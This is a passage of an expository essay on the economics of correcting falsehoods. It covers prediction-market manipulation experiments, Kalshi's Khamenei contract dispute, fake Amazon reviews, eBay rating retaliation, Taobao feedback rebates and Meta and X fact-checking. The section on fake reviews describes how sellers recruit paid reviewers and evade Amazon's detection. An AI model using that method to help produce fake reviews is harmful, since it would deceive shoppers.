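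Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that such a campaign may improve the forecast. Their model adapts a standard one in which some traders have private information, others trade for unrelated reasons, and prices respond to the combined orders. They add a manipulator who is worse off the further the price ends up from some target. The other traders don't know the target. If they expect the manipulator to add 5 points on average, they subtract 5, so the average target has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the push remains and acts like noise. Informed traders can profit by betting against it, so they have more reason to gather information, and prices can become more accurate on average.

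In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that once everyone else has traded, each extra purchase by a manipulator makes the price less accurate. He argues that the benefit comes earlier, when the prospect of winning a manipulator's money draws in people who would otherwise have stayed away. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the extra noise and the extra research it makes profitable cancel exactly. In Hanson and Oprea's, the extra research can outweigh the noise. Both models depend on informed traders who can enter the market and have enough money to trade.

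Laboratory experiments have had mixed results on whether manipulators can mislead people who rely on market prices. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues gave traders private clues about the value of an asset and asked outsiders to estimate that value from the market price alone. In one version, some traders cared about what the outsiders would guess and tried to push the price, but the outsiders' forecasts did not suffer. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) used well-funded manipulators whose only aim was to manipulate the market. They destroyed the market's ability to gather information and misled the forecasters who relied on it. Much of the difference is probably due to how much money the manipulators had compared with everyone else.

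### Random bets on 817 markets

Real attempts at manipulation are hard to study because nobody knows where the price would have gone without them. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided this problem by manipulating prices at random. They used Manifold, a website where users create and settle their own markets with a play currency called mana. At the time, users could donate mana to charity at a rate of 100 mana to $1, but could not exchange it for cash.

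Between December 2023 and April 2024, the two economists randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 points in one group, bought enough "no" shares to lower it by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. Because the bets reflected no information, a market that responds only to evidence should have reversed their effect on the price. The bets created a 10-point gap between the average prices of the first two groups, and the economists tracked how fast it closed.

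| Time since the bets | Gap between the "yes" and "no" groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

After two months, more than half the distortion remained. Markets with more traders than the median reversed 33 per cent of it in the first week, compared with 17 per cent in the other markets. The reversal was 47 per cent where Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, covered the same question and 23 per cent where it did not, although that difference is only weakly significant.

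Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation is that traders learn from the price. In their model, a trader who privately believes 50 per cent and sees a price of 55 may settle on 52, which makes the false price partly self-confirming. An outside estimate such as Metaculus's gives traders another source of information. The experiment differs from Hanson and Oprea's work, in which traders discount an attempt to move the price that they expect, because traders on Manifold had no reason to expect one.

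Correcting the error also paid very little. Manifold sets prices by a formula, and with the pool of shares that Rasooly and Rozzi assume in their simulations, moving a price from 50 to 55 costs about 105 mana. A trader who was sure that 50 was right would spend about 95 mana moving it back and expect to make about 5 mana, worth 5 cents as a charity donation. They also left out any market that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move. Their results therefore apply mainly to thin markets, which have few traders and little money.

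Late in 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets that paid out in a currency users could exchange for dollars. They pushed prices by 4 points instead of 5 and spent $15.72 on an average trade. The resulting price gap closed faster than in the full play-money sample but remained on every day they measured. Among markets with recent trading, the two currencies gave similar results, which suggests that the number of active traders mattered more than the kind of money. Nobody has run this experiment on markets worth millions. The pair's model predicts that a push of the same size would last longer there because it costs more to undo, although such markets would presumably also attract richer opponents.

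Evidence from Kalshi, where people bet real money, suggests that mistaken bettors' losses fund the winnings of better-informed ones. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) analysed 41.6 million trades there and found that traders bet too heavily on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". Market makers, the firms that stand ready to take either side of a trade, earn enough from these bettors to cover their losses to people who know more than they do. Hanson's argument depends on this transfer of money. The finding doesn't establish that the bettors were deceived, since many people may buy a long shot for the same reason they buy a lottery ticket.

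### What a claim needs before anyone can trade it

A bet against a falsehood pays only at resolution, when an event or ruling settles whether the claim was true. The terms have to define what counts and set a deadline, and somebody has to be willing to take the other side. A bet on Ali Khamenei's fall from power seemed to meet all three conditions.

In January 2026, Kalshi opened a market on whether Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by various dates. According to the *Risch v Kalshi complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by two traders, the summary on the market's page stated that contracts would pay out if he left office before 1 March. On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed him. Kalshi stopped trading at 2:59 pm and announced at 10:06 pm that the contracts would settle at the last price before his death. It relied on a clause covering leaders who leave office solely because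 they die. Adam Risch, one of the plaintiffs, had spent about $160 on contracts at 6 to 28 cents each, which would have paid $1,365 at full value. The plaintiffs say that Kalshi had not adequately disclosed the clause and that it later called its earlier wording "grammatically ambiguous".

Harper and Bambauer (2026) explain in *Truth Markets and Their Discontents* that Kalshi had the clause to avoid rewarding anyone for a killing. On 2 March, Kalshi asked to write the rule explicitly into its rulebook, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. Polymarket also had trouble with its Khamenei contract, on which traders had wagered more than $115 million. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported that three days after the strikes, Polymarket had still paid nobody because traders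 were arguing over the timeline of the attack.

The clause also changes what the price means. Suppose a trader who knows the rule thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Khamenei will die before the deadline and a 3 per cent chance that he will leave office alive. If the contract pays only the last price, p, when he dies, it is worth 0.03 + 0.5 × p, so a fair p is 6 cents, even though the trader sees a 53 per cent chance that he will be gone. On the morning of the strikes, Kalshi displayed a chance of about 6 to 7 per cent. Anyone who took that figure as the chance that Khamenei would soon be gone could have been wrong by a factor of about nine, even if traders had priced the contract perfectly.

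Claims about the past are harder to bet on. Harper and Bambauer discuss "retrodiction" markets, where people would bet on whether, say, the Moon landing was faked. No future event will settle that question, so the market needs an arbiter, as bounty schemes do. People who think the landing was faked mostly expect any official panel to be in on it, so they would expect to lose money by betting on what they believe. The price would then forecast the panel's ruling, and almost everyone already agrees on what that would be.

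Some prediction markets have no arbiter and treat the market price as the verdict. Traders can then make money only by selling at a better price, so a bet against the hoax pays only after the believers have changed their minds. A wealthy group of believers could keep the price wherever they liked. Shares are different, because a fraudulent company eventually runs out of cash whatever its shareholders think.

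Retrodiction is more likely to work when new evidence is due on a known date, such as an audit or a court judgment. Even then, a thinly traded market may not pay enough to persuade the person who has the evidence to reveal it. Harper and Bambauer give the example of a congressional aide who could expose a bribe but would not do it for $10,000 if it meant losing a job.

Their example of a misleading statistic raises a different difficulty. The number of people who die of cancer keeps rising, but the death rate adjusted for an ageing population is falling. Someone who quotes the rising number to suggest that cancer is becoming more dangerous is using a true statement to lead listeners to a false conclusion. A contract on whether deaths will rise next year would settle "yes", and one on whether the adjusted rate will rise would settle "no". Neither would earn a corrector anything, because nobody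 disputes either figure. A contract would have to refer to the conclusion listeners draw. A judge could apply a standard such as "materially misleading", but traders would then again be betting on how the judge will rule.

### Which public falsehoods qualify

The false claims that suit a prediction market are mostly predictions or news about decisions that somebody will soon have to announce. Rumours that a minister will resign this month, that a government will ban a product by January, or that an election will not take place all come with a date and an official record. Claims about motives, blame, private conduct or the distant past usually have neither. Sometimes a claim about the past implies something that can be checked later. A person who says that an election was stolen can be offered a bet that a court will overturn the result by a certain date. But the believer can refuse the bet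 and keep the belief by replying that the courts are corrupt too.

Regulation can keep some of the falsehoods that matter most out of prediction markets. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) describes a rule approved in December by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator. The agency can review contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and unlawful activity for 90 days and block any it finds contrary to the public interest. A false report that a leader is dead or a war has begun may therefore have no legal American market to correct it. Most sports contracts are likely to pass, and according to Sieroty the rule favours those with "objective and verifiable settlement criteria". Sport made up 58 per cent of Kalshi's volume in November, down from 91 per cent at the start of the year.

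A market could, in principle, have paid for testing the water in the invented town. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the state laboratory finds the water unsafe by the end of March, and "yes" trades at 40 cents. A sceptic buys 50,000 "no" contracts at 60 cents, spends $20,000 on having the laboratory test the water, and publishes the result. The contracts bring in a profit of $20,000, which just covers the test. For this to work, believers have to stake $20,000 in total, or 40 cents per resident. The sceptic's buying would also push up the price of "no", so the sceptic would need more believers than that, or more confident ones. But few of the residents who have already spent $100 each on bottled water because of the rumour would think of betting on it as well.

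## Fake reviews on Amazon and inflated ratings on eBay

A shopper who recognizes a false star rating can only buy something else. Nobody can sell a rating short, and few people would bet on whether a product deserves its rating, so ratings are inexploitable in much the same way as overpriced houses. On Amazon, many sellers pay for positive reviews, which makes the ratings deceptive. On eBay, ratings rose to nearly perfect levels without the need for fake reviews because unhappy buyers kept quiet, some out of fear of the seller.

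### How sellers buy five-star reviews

An Amazon seller who wants fake reviews can recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. The seller posts a photo of the product, and a member buys it on Amazon at full price, posts a five-star review and gets the money back through PayPal. Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase" because the member bought the product. Sellers ask members to write long reviews with photos and to wait about ten days before posting them. Instead of sending a link, which Amazon's software might detect, they tell members which words to search for.

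For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into these groups between October 2019 and June 2020. The assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers, and the economists tracked each product's reviews, price, advertising and sales rank on Amazon. On an average day in 2020 they found about 23 groups with about 16,000 members each, although many people probably belonged to several. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but new ones soon replaced them.

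The products already averaged 4.4 stars when recruiting began, compared with 4.2 for other products on the same search pages, though earlier campaigns may have raised their ratings. Sellers began recruiting reviewers for only 17 of the products in their first week on sale. Almost none of the products came from a well-known brand.

For each fake review, the seller loses the product and pays sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's commission on the sale. The table applies the economists' formula to two $25 products, assuming an 8 per cent commission and no extra payment to the reviewer.

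| | Costs $15 to make | Costs $20 to make |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one fake review | $19.40 | $24.40 |
| Profit on one ordinary sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

If the worse product also costs less to make, fake reviews are most profitable for the seller who offers the poorest value. The formula leaves out the risk of punishment, and it assumes that a bought review attracts as many customers to a bad product as to a good one.

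### What the reviews did to sales and to buyers

In the weeks after recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and the average new rating rose by about 0.11 stars. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to about 20, including the purchases by the paid reviewers. But many sellers cut their prices and advertised more at the same time, so these figures don't show how much the fake reviews contributed.

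He and his co-authors separated the effects with the help of an accident. In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Seventy-four products had started recruiting around that date, and their sellers got little or no increase in reviews for their money. The economists compared them with about 1,300 products that had recruited at other times. Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best seller. The rank number of the unlucky products rose by about 22 per cent, meaning that they sold worse, while that of the others fell by about 16 per cent. The reviews therefore left a product's rank number about 31 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. (The paper gives 45.5 per cent, which is the same gap measured from the lower number.)

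The pandemic reached America in the same weeks as the purge and might itself have hurt the 74 products. To check, the economists reran the comparison as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or four weeks later, and found no difference between the groups either time. The 74 products were also older than the rest, and the study tried to correct for this by matching similar products.

Sherry He and colleagues found that after Amazon sellers stopped buying fake reviews, their products' average ratings fell below their level at the start of the campaign, and the share of one-star reviews rose. For products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. These results are evidence against the argument, made by some economists, that fake reviews could be harmless because the seller of a good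 new product might buy a few to get it noticed, much like advertising, and the product would then earn real praise. In that case, ratings should hold up after the seller stops paying. Some angry buyers may have exaggerated to drag the average back down, but they would hardly have bothered if the product had been as good as its reviews.

So buyers do correct these ratings, but only after the seller has benefited. Amazon was also slow. It eventually deleted about 43 per cent of the reviews on the products in the study, and it seems to have chosen the right ones, since most had five stars. But deletion took more than 100 days on average, with a median of 53 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. Products also kept their improved position in Amazon's search results for at least two months after the campaign, even as their sales fell.

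### Reviews written by AI

Most measurements of AI-written reviews come from companies that sell detection services. Pangram Labs examined about 30,000 reviews of bestselling Amazon products in 2025 and classed about 3 per cent as AI-written. Of those, more than nine in ten carried the "Verified Purchase" label and roughly three quarters gave five stars, compared with 59 per cent of the reviews it attributed to people. In late 2024 the Transparency Company, another detection firm, reported on 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. It judged nearly 14 per cent likely to be fake and was confident that 2.3 million, or about 3 per cent of the total, were at least partly written by AI.

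The 3 per cent could overstate fraud, because an honest customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph. It could also understate AI use, because the detectors miss some AI text. Models have improved a great deal since both studies.

AI should matter less for fake reviews on Amazon than on sites that let anyone post. In the $25 example, the seller spends $19.40 on a fake review but almost nothing on the writing, which the reviewer does in return for a free product. Only about 15 per cent of the products in the Facebook groups came with an extra payment, which averaged $6.24. A chatbot can save the reviewer some time, but the seller still has to give away the product. On a site that doesn't check for a purchase, writing is most of the work, so AI removes nearly the whole cost.

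### Who would gain by exposing a bought review

The cheated buyer knows the most about the product but has the least to gain from posting an honest review. Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026), in *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, cite an experiment by Akesson and colleagues in which fake reviews cost shoppers about 12 cents per dollar spent, or $3 on a $25 product. An honest review that kept a thousand other people from making the same mistake would save them $3,000, but the reviewer would receive none of it. A buyer who wants the money back can return the product, but a return doesn't change the rating.

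Honest rivals lose sales to the cheat, but the loss is usually spread among many of them. Suppose the fake reviews bring in four extra sales a week for eight weeks, taken from 20 competing products that earn $8 on each sale. The rivals lose $256 in total, or $12.80 each, which would hardly pay for an hour spent gathering evidence. A rival could make more by using fake reviews too. If the goods cost $15, a fake review pays for itself after three extra sales.

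Suing over fake reviews can be worthwhile when a market has few sellers. Vitamins Online, a supplement seller, sued its competitor NatureWise in 2013, alleging among other things that it had manipulated its Amazon reviews by giving reviewers free products and having employees vote on reviews. A federal court in Utah ordered NatureWise in 2020 to hand over about $9.5 million in profits, and an appeals court upheld that award in 2023. The two companies had been the main sellers in their market segment for part of the period, so a court could presume that what one gained the other lost. Even so, the award came about seven years after the suit was filed.

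A specialist detection service could in theory spread the cost of checking reviews over millions of shoppers. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, a researcher explains that sellers who buy reviews have to draw on a fairly small pool of people. The same reviewers therefore appear on many of the suspect products, and anyone who maps these connections can identify those products accurately.

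Fakespot offered shoppers a service of this kind, estimating how many of a product's reviews were genuine. Mozilla bought it in 2023 and built a version into its Firefox browser. It closed that version on 10 June 2025 and the rest of Fakespot on 1 July. Mozilla gave a one-line reason in *Investing in what moves the internet forward* (2025), that the idea "didn't fit a model we could sustain". It published no accounts for Fakespot, and in the same announcement it closed Pocket, its service for saving articles, to concentrate on Firefox. So Fakespot's closure doesn't prove that shoppers won't pay for corrections. But it fits the free-riding problem, since a shopper can learn from Fakespot's verdict without helping to pay for it.

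Such verdicts may also help shoppers less than one would expect. Knapp and Stelzeneder tested this with envelopes, half of which contained $5 and half nothing. A sender who got an empty envelope could label it truthfully or claim that it held $5, and earned $3 if the receiver opened it. About 57 per cent lied. For every 100 full envelopes, 57 empty ones therefore carried the same label, so an envelope labelled as holding $5 had about a 64 per cent chance of being full. The economists asked 365 receivers for the lowest price at which they would sell their envelope, and later asked the same about a lottery ticket with identical odds. They used the difference between the two prices to measure each person's mistake.

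Some receivers were told the share of liars, which is roughly what Fakespot told its users. Others got a tool that converted any guess about that share into the probability that the envelope was empty, and another group got both. None of these measures significantly reduced mistakes across the whole sample, but they did help men, people with more education and people who scored well on a reasoning test. Akesson's team got better results by teaching shoppers about fake reviews, which cut the shoppers' losses by nearly half. The envelope experiment is simpler than shopping from a product page, and Fakespot also displayed an adjusted rating, so its users didn't have to do the calculation themselves.

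That leaves the platform, which holds the records of who bought and reviewed what. Amazon has used them in court as well as in its software. It sued more than 1,000 people in 2015 for selling reviews on Fiverr, a freelance website, and in July 2022 it sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups. But Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022) pointed out that unknown small sellers still have a strong incentive to buy reviews.

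### The American rule on fake reviews

Governments can do the correcting when nobody else earns enough from it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, adopted a rule in 2024 that took effect on 21 October of that year. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), it covers six practices:

- writing, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist, never used the product or misdescribe their experience, which covers most invented AI reviews;
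- paying for a review on condition that it is positive or negative;
- posting reviews as an owner, employee or relative without saying so;
- running a supposedly independent review site that the reviewed company controls;
- suppressing bad reviews, whether by intimidation or by hiding them and presenting the rest as complete;
- trading in fake followers, likes and similar signs of popularity.

Morgan Lewis' *FTC Issues Final Rule on Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) put the maximum penalty at $51,744 per violation when the rule came out, and it has since risen to $53,088. A penalty this large can deter cheating even if the agency rarely catches anyone. If a fake review for the $15 product brings in five extra sales, the seller makes about $20 after paying for the review, so a chance of about one in 2,600 of paying the full penalty would wipe out the expected profit. But the penalty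 only deters sellers the agency can reach. He and colleagues found American trademark records for the sellers of about 70 per cent of their products, and 84 per cent of those products came from sellers in China. A small exporter in Shenzhen can abandon an account and has little to fear from an American fine.

For more than a year the agency did very little in public. In December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes as its first public enforcement step. In April 2026 it announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement they claimed would make children taller. The agency alleged that the company had rewarded customers for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones.

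In May the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company that takes calls for home repairs. Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme* reports that the complaint alleges more than 15,000 fictitious business profiles on Google's search and maps. According to the FTC, the company invented five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from real customers, which makes it harder for buyers to correct a false rating. If ten cheated customers each leave one star, 90 invented five-star reviews bring the average up to 4.6. The company doesn't have to give away products or services to get these reviews, because the repair firms in the profiles do not exist and nobody has to buy anything.

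The largest case so far concerns Shein, the Singapore-based fashion retailer. On 24 November 2026 the Federal Trade Commission announced that Shein would pay $100 million to settle allegations that included suppressing negative reviews, misleading customers about delivery times and misdescribing the origin of its cotton. The money will go to customers. Shein told the Associated Press that the agreement was not an admission of liability and that it disagreed with parts of the agency's account (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). Shein listed its shares in Hong Kong in September, so a short seller could now profit from exposing it.

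### Silence and retaliation on eBay

Most buyers on eBay deal with a seller they have never bought from before, and they judge the seller by the percentage of past ratings that were positive. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), a study of eBay's internal data by the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, found that the average seller scored 99.3 per cent and the median seller 100 per cent. Buyers had many more bad experiences than those figures imply, but most of the disappointed ones left without rating the seller.

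Part of the reason was that sellers could retaliate. eBay originally let buyers and sellers rate each other, and both could see a rating as soon as it appeared. Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels found in *Engineering Trust* (2013) that sellers tended to answer praise with praise and complaints with complaints, and that a negative reply often came soon after the complaint. Other sellers might refuse to deal with a buyer who had a bad rating, so many buyers chose not to complain.

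In the profit test, retaliation adds to r. Suppose a disappointed buyer would get $1 worth of satisfaction from warning others, and typing the warning takes 50 cents' worth of effort. Without the threat of retaliation, the buyer comes out 50 cents ahead and posts the warning. If there is a 40 per cent chance of a reply that does $3 of damage, r is $1.20 and the buyer keeps quiet. Very small costs decide whether the buyer posts because the buyer gains so little from posting.

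The three economists compared two remedies in a laboratory market where sellers could ship something worse than the buyer had paid for. One hid both ratings until each side had submitted its own or time had run out. The other added a separate rating that only buyers gave and that sellers could not trace to individual buyers. Both made the ratings more informative and led to more successful trade than the old system. eBay added the buyers-only rating to its existing one in 2007, and the new scores varied more from seller to seller than the existing ones.

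In May 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl, 2016) found that buyers became more satisfied after the change, while sellers left the site no faster than before. The improvement therefore seems to have come mostly from existing sellers taking more care once buyers could complain safely. However, honest sellers lost a way to warn each other about buyers who never pay.

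After the 2008 change ended retaliation, buyers still often left no rating because they had nothing to gain from complaining. The near-perfect scores that Nosko and Tadelis reported come from this later period. They proposed a measure that takes unrated sales into account by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales. If two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, but one made 120 sales and the other 200, both score 99 per cent on eBay's measure. On the new measure, the first scores 82.5 per cent and the second 49.5 per cent. The average across eBay was about 64 per cent, which left far more room for differences in buyers' experiences to show.

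The economists then tested the measure. For a randomly chosen group of shoppers, eBay secretly gave more prominence in search results to sellers who did well on it. Those shoppers were more likely to buy on eBay again. The secrecy probably helped. If sellers had known that missing ratings counted against them, they would have had a reason to pester every customer for a good rating, and a missing rating would have stopped meaning much.

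### Paying for honest feedback on Taobao

From 2012, sellers on Taobao, the Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, could offer buyers a rebate for leaving feedback on a particular product. The seller committed the money in advance, and Taobao's software decided whether the feedback was informative enough to earn it. A detailed complaint earned as much as detailed praise. In the Facebook groups, by contrast, the refund depends on a five-star review. The FTC's rule makes the same distinction by banning payment for reviews that express a particular opinion.

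Buying honest reports makes sense only for a seller who expects them to be good. Suppose two sellers each offer their next 100 customers $1 apiece for a report, and 60 reply, which costs each seller $60. The good seller gets 57 favourable reports, which bring in 30 extra sales at $8 each, or $240, for a gain of $180. The bad seller gets 30 complaints. The offer attracts five extra customers, worth $40, before the complaints pile up, and then the seller loses 40 sales, worth $320. The bad seller ends up $340 worse off than if it had offered nothing. Buyers who understand this can treat the offer as a sign of quality before reading any reports. The same reasoning applies when a seller deposits money to back an advertising claim.

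Lingfang Li, Steven Tadelis and Xiaolan Zhou tested the idea on Taobao's data in *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (2020). Sellers who offered rebates were of higher quality, and products with a rebate sold nearly 30 per cent more. Sellers chose when to take part, so other things they did at the same time may explain some of the increase. The scheme also depends on bad sellers having something to lose, since one who can close a shop and reopen under a new name might collect the early sales and disappear before the complaints arrive.

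Good sellers pay for the rebate, which gives buyers a private reason to provide a public good. Bad sellers don't offer rebates, so the rebate exposes them only indirectly. Once most good sellers offer rebates, shoppers can start to question the sellers who don't.

### Whether a marketplace's interest in trust is enough

A common reply is that marketplaces will fix the problem themselves, since shoppers who feel cheated go elsewhere. The profit test partly supports this. A marketplace already has the records, so checking costs it little, and it can delete a fake review without persuading anyone. It also collects a fee on every later sale that trust makes possible, so its share of the gain is much larger than any buyer's or rival's. The eBay experiment supports the reply too, since meeting better sellers brought shoppers back.

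The same experiment shows why sellers cannot be left to police themselves. A buyer who has a bad experience with one seller tends to think less of eBay as a whole, so the seller bears only part of the damage, and eBay and its other sellers bear the rest.

How much a marketplace gains from acting against fake reviews depends on how many shoppers it would otherwise lose. Amazon's 8 per cent fee on a $25 product is $2. If a shopper would otherwise bring in $150 in fees over the next few years, Amazon loses money on a deceptive sale when the sale raises the chance of that shopper leaving for good by more than about 1.3 percentage points. A newcomer might well leave after one bad purchase, but a loyal customer with no convenient alternative would return the product and keep shopping, so Amazon would lose little by acting slowly. Some of the $2 is not extra income, because Amazon would have earned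 a similar fee if the shopper had bought an honest rival's product. This weakens the temptation to tolerate fakes, but also gives Amazon little immediate reason to care which seller wins the sale.

Amazon's record is consistent with caring about trust up to a point. It said it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. He and colleagues could not see reviews that Amazon stopped before they appeared, so their figure of 43 per cent understates its effort. Amazon may delete slowly because the suspicious pattern shows up only after the same people have reviewed several products. But its purge in March 2020 prevented most of the benefit of the campaigns it caught, which suggests that Amazon could do more than it usually did. It also seems to have left the offenders' search positions alone, although lowering them would have cost it almost nothing.

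A marketplace also has no power over other companies' sites. The recruiting happened on Facebook, which earns nothing from shoppers' trust in Amazon and loses little when that trust fades. When a marketplace is itself accused of hiding bad reviews, as Shein was, its interest in looking trustworthy works against shoppers.

The American rule does not punish a site merely for hosting other people's fake reviews. Since April 2025, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has required businesses that publish consumer reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fake ones out. This gives sites a legal reason to act faster, even if being slow would lose them few customers.

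## Corrections on Facebook, X and Weibo

A marketplace that tolerates fake reviews risks losing shoppers, but a social network risks less by tolerating false posts, because they can hold people's attention at least as well as true ones and the network sells that attention to advertisers. *The Great Retreat* (2026), a white paper from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, cites measurements from four EU countries showing that low-credibility Facebook accounts got up to seven times as much engagement per post as credible ones, relative to their number of followers.

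Most people who recognize that a post is false gain too little from correcting it to bother, so a platform that wants corrections has to find people to write them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays professionals to do this in much of the world. X, formerly Twitter, relies mainly on unpaid volunteers. Weibo, a Chinese service similar to X, began paying its users for corrections in May 2025.

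### Professional fact-checkers on Facebook

Since 2016, Meta has paid independent organisations to check posts. A fact-checker picks a suspicious post, gathers evidence, publishes an article and gives the post a rating such as "False". Meta then labels the post and links to the article. It also shows posts rated false to fewer people, though it has not disclosed exactly how. Its software looks for copies of the claim and labels those too, so one article can cover thousands of posts. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) cites Meta's count of 49.34 million labelled items in the EU in 2025.

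Meta pays for the work, which gets round free riding in the same way as a council paying to test the invented town's water.

In *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cagé, Gallo and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of fact-checking. They worked in partnership with Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency, which runs the world's largest fact-checking operation. According to Indicator, a publication about digital deception, one of the researchers worked as a fact-checker in AFP's French unit for 18 months from December 2021 and recorded the origin, topic and popularity of 944 stories. The AFP team considered stories at a daily meeting and checked only some, dropping others for lack of time or conclusive evidence. The researchers compared the checked stories with the dropped ones.

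Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose a checked story and a similar unchecked one each get 1,000 shares a day. A week later the unchecked story is down to 500 because people have lost interest, and the checked one is down to 460. The method attributes only the 40-share difference, or 8 per cent of the 500, to the fact-check. The researchers made one such comparison between stories and another between posts within the checked stories.

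Fact-checking reduced the circulation of false stories on Facebook by about 8 per cent. The whole reduction came from stories rated "False", and milder ratings had no measurable effect. Posters also responded to fact-checks. Publishing one more than doubled the number of posts that disappeared from the story, and people whose posts appeared in a checked story became less likely to share misinformation later.

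An 8 per cent cut is small for an entirely false story, but it doesn't include the falsehoods that posters went on to avoid, which may matter more over time. The comparison is also imperfect, because stories without conclusive evidence against them are probably murkier than those AFP could refute, and may fade at a different speed. The result also doesn't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the reduced reach that came with it. Only "False" ratings worked, which would fit either explanation, since a clear verdict may persuade people better and Meta also uses that rating to limit distribution.

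Other evidence also indicates that corrected posts often disappear. Cazzamatta (2026), in *From moderation to chaos*, followed up 2,053 articles by 16 of Meta's partners in Europe and Latin America and found that about 30 per cent of the false content had gone. She could not tell whether Facebook or the original posters had deleted it, but the AFP study suggests that posters did some of the deleting.

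### A single large customer

In January 2025 Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. He accused fact-checkers of political bias and of destroying trust, but Indicator noted that he offered no evidence. In April Meta replaced the fact-checkers with volunteer-written notes modelled on those of X.

The programme survives elsewhere, but Meta renewed many of its foreign contracts only until the end of 2026, often for much less money. On 9 September 2026 it let users in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America sign up to write notes. During the test, Meta will not show the notes to the public, and professional fact-checking will continue there. *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (Buenos Aires Times) reports that Meta hopes notes will end the need for the programme, though it has given no date.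 *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, asked it not to treat notes as a direct replacement. The board argued that the two serve different purposes and that notes often rely on professional fact-checks.

Meta still takes part in the fact-checking section of the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, but in its reports it reserves the right to reconsider. YouTube, Google Search, Bing and LinkedIn have already withdrawn from that section.

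Meta's decisions matter so much because fact-checkers have few other customers. Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) counted nearly 160 fact-checking projects in Meta's programme in early 2025, about a third of all those active worldwide. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), based on a February survey of 141 organisations, found that they got an average of 34.3 per cent of their revenue from Meta in 2025, down from 45.5 per cent a year earlier. Grants became the largest source, at 46.2 per cent. More than a third of the organisations cut staff, and 76 per cent described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

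Over the same year, 62 per cent of these organisations said their audience had grown. In most businesses a larger audience would bring in more money, but 96.4 per cent of the organisations put no fact-checks behind a paywall. A paywall would keep out the people who had seen the falsehood, since they are the least likely to pay to learn that it was false. So someone other than the readers has to fund the work, however many people read it.

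Fact-checking has survived the loss of American funding. PolitiFact (2026) reports that 437 fact-checkers were active worldwide in mid-2026, only 27 fewer than at the 2024 peak. But more than half of the organisations surveyed depended on one source for at least half of their income. A platform can stop buying corrections when they become a political burden, and it bears little of the harm that follows. In the profit test, Meta's r rose while its k stayed small.

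### Notes that opponents agree on

X calls its system Community Notes. Any eligible user can join, write a short note under a post and rate notes by other people. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Its software works out who usually disagrees from their past ratings, without asking anyone about politics. In its basic form, the published method predicts each rating as

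rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where the parts mean the following:

- **μ** is the average rating across all notes, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0.
- **i_u** is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- **f_u** and **f_n** are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side.
- **i_n** is how helpful the note is once the other parts have explained as much as they can.

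The software fits the values to all the ratings so far and shows the note if i_n is about 0.40 or more. The term f_u × f_n accounts for most of the support from like-minded raters, so that support does little to get the note shown.

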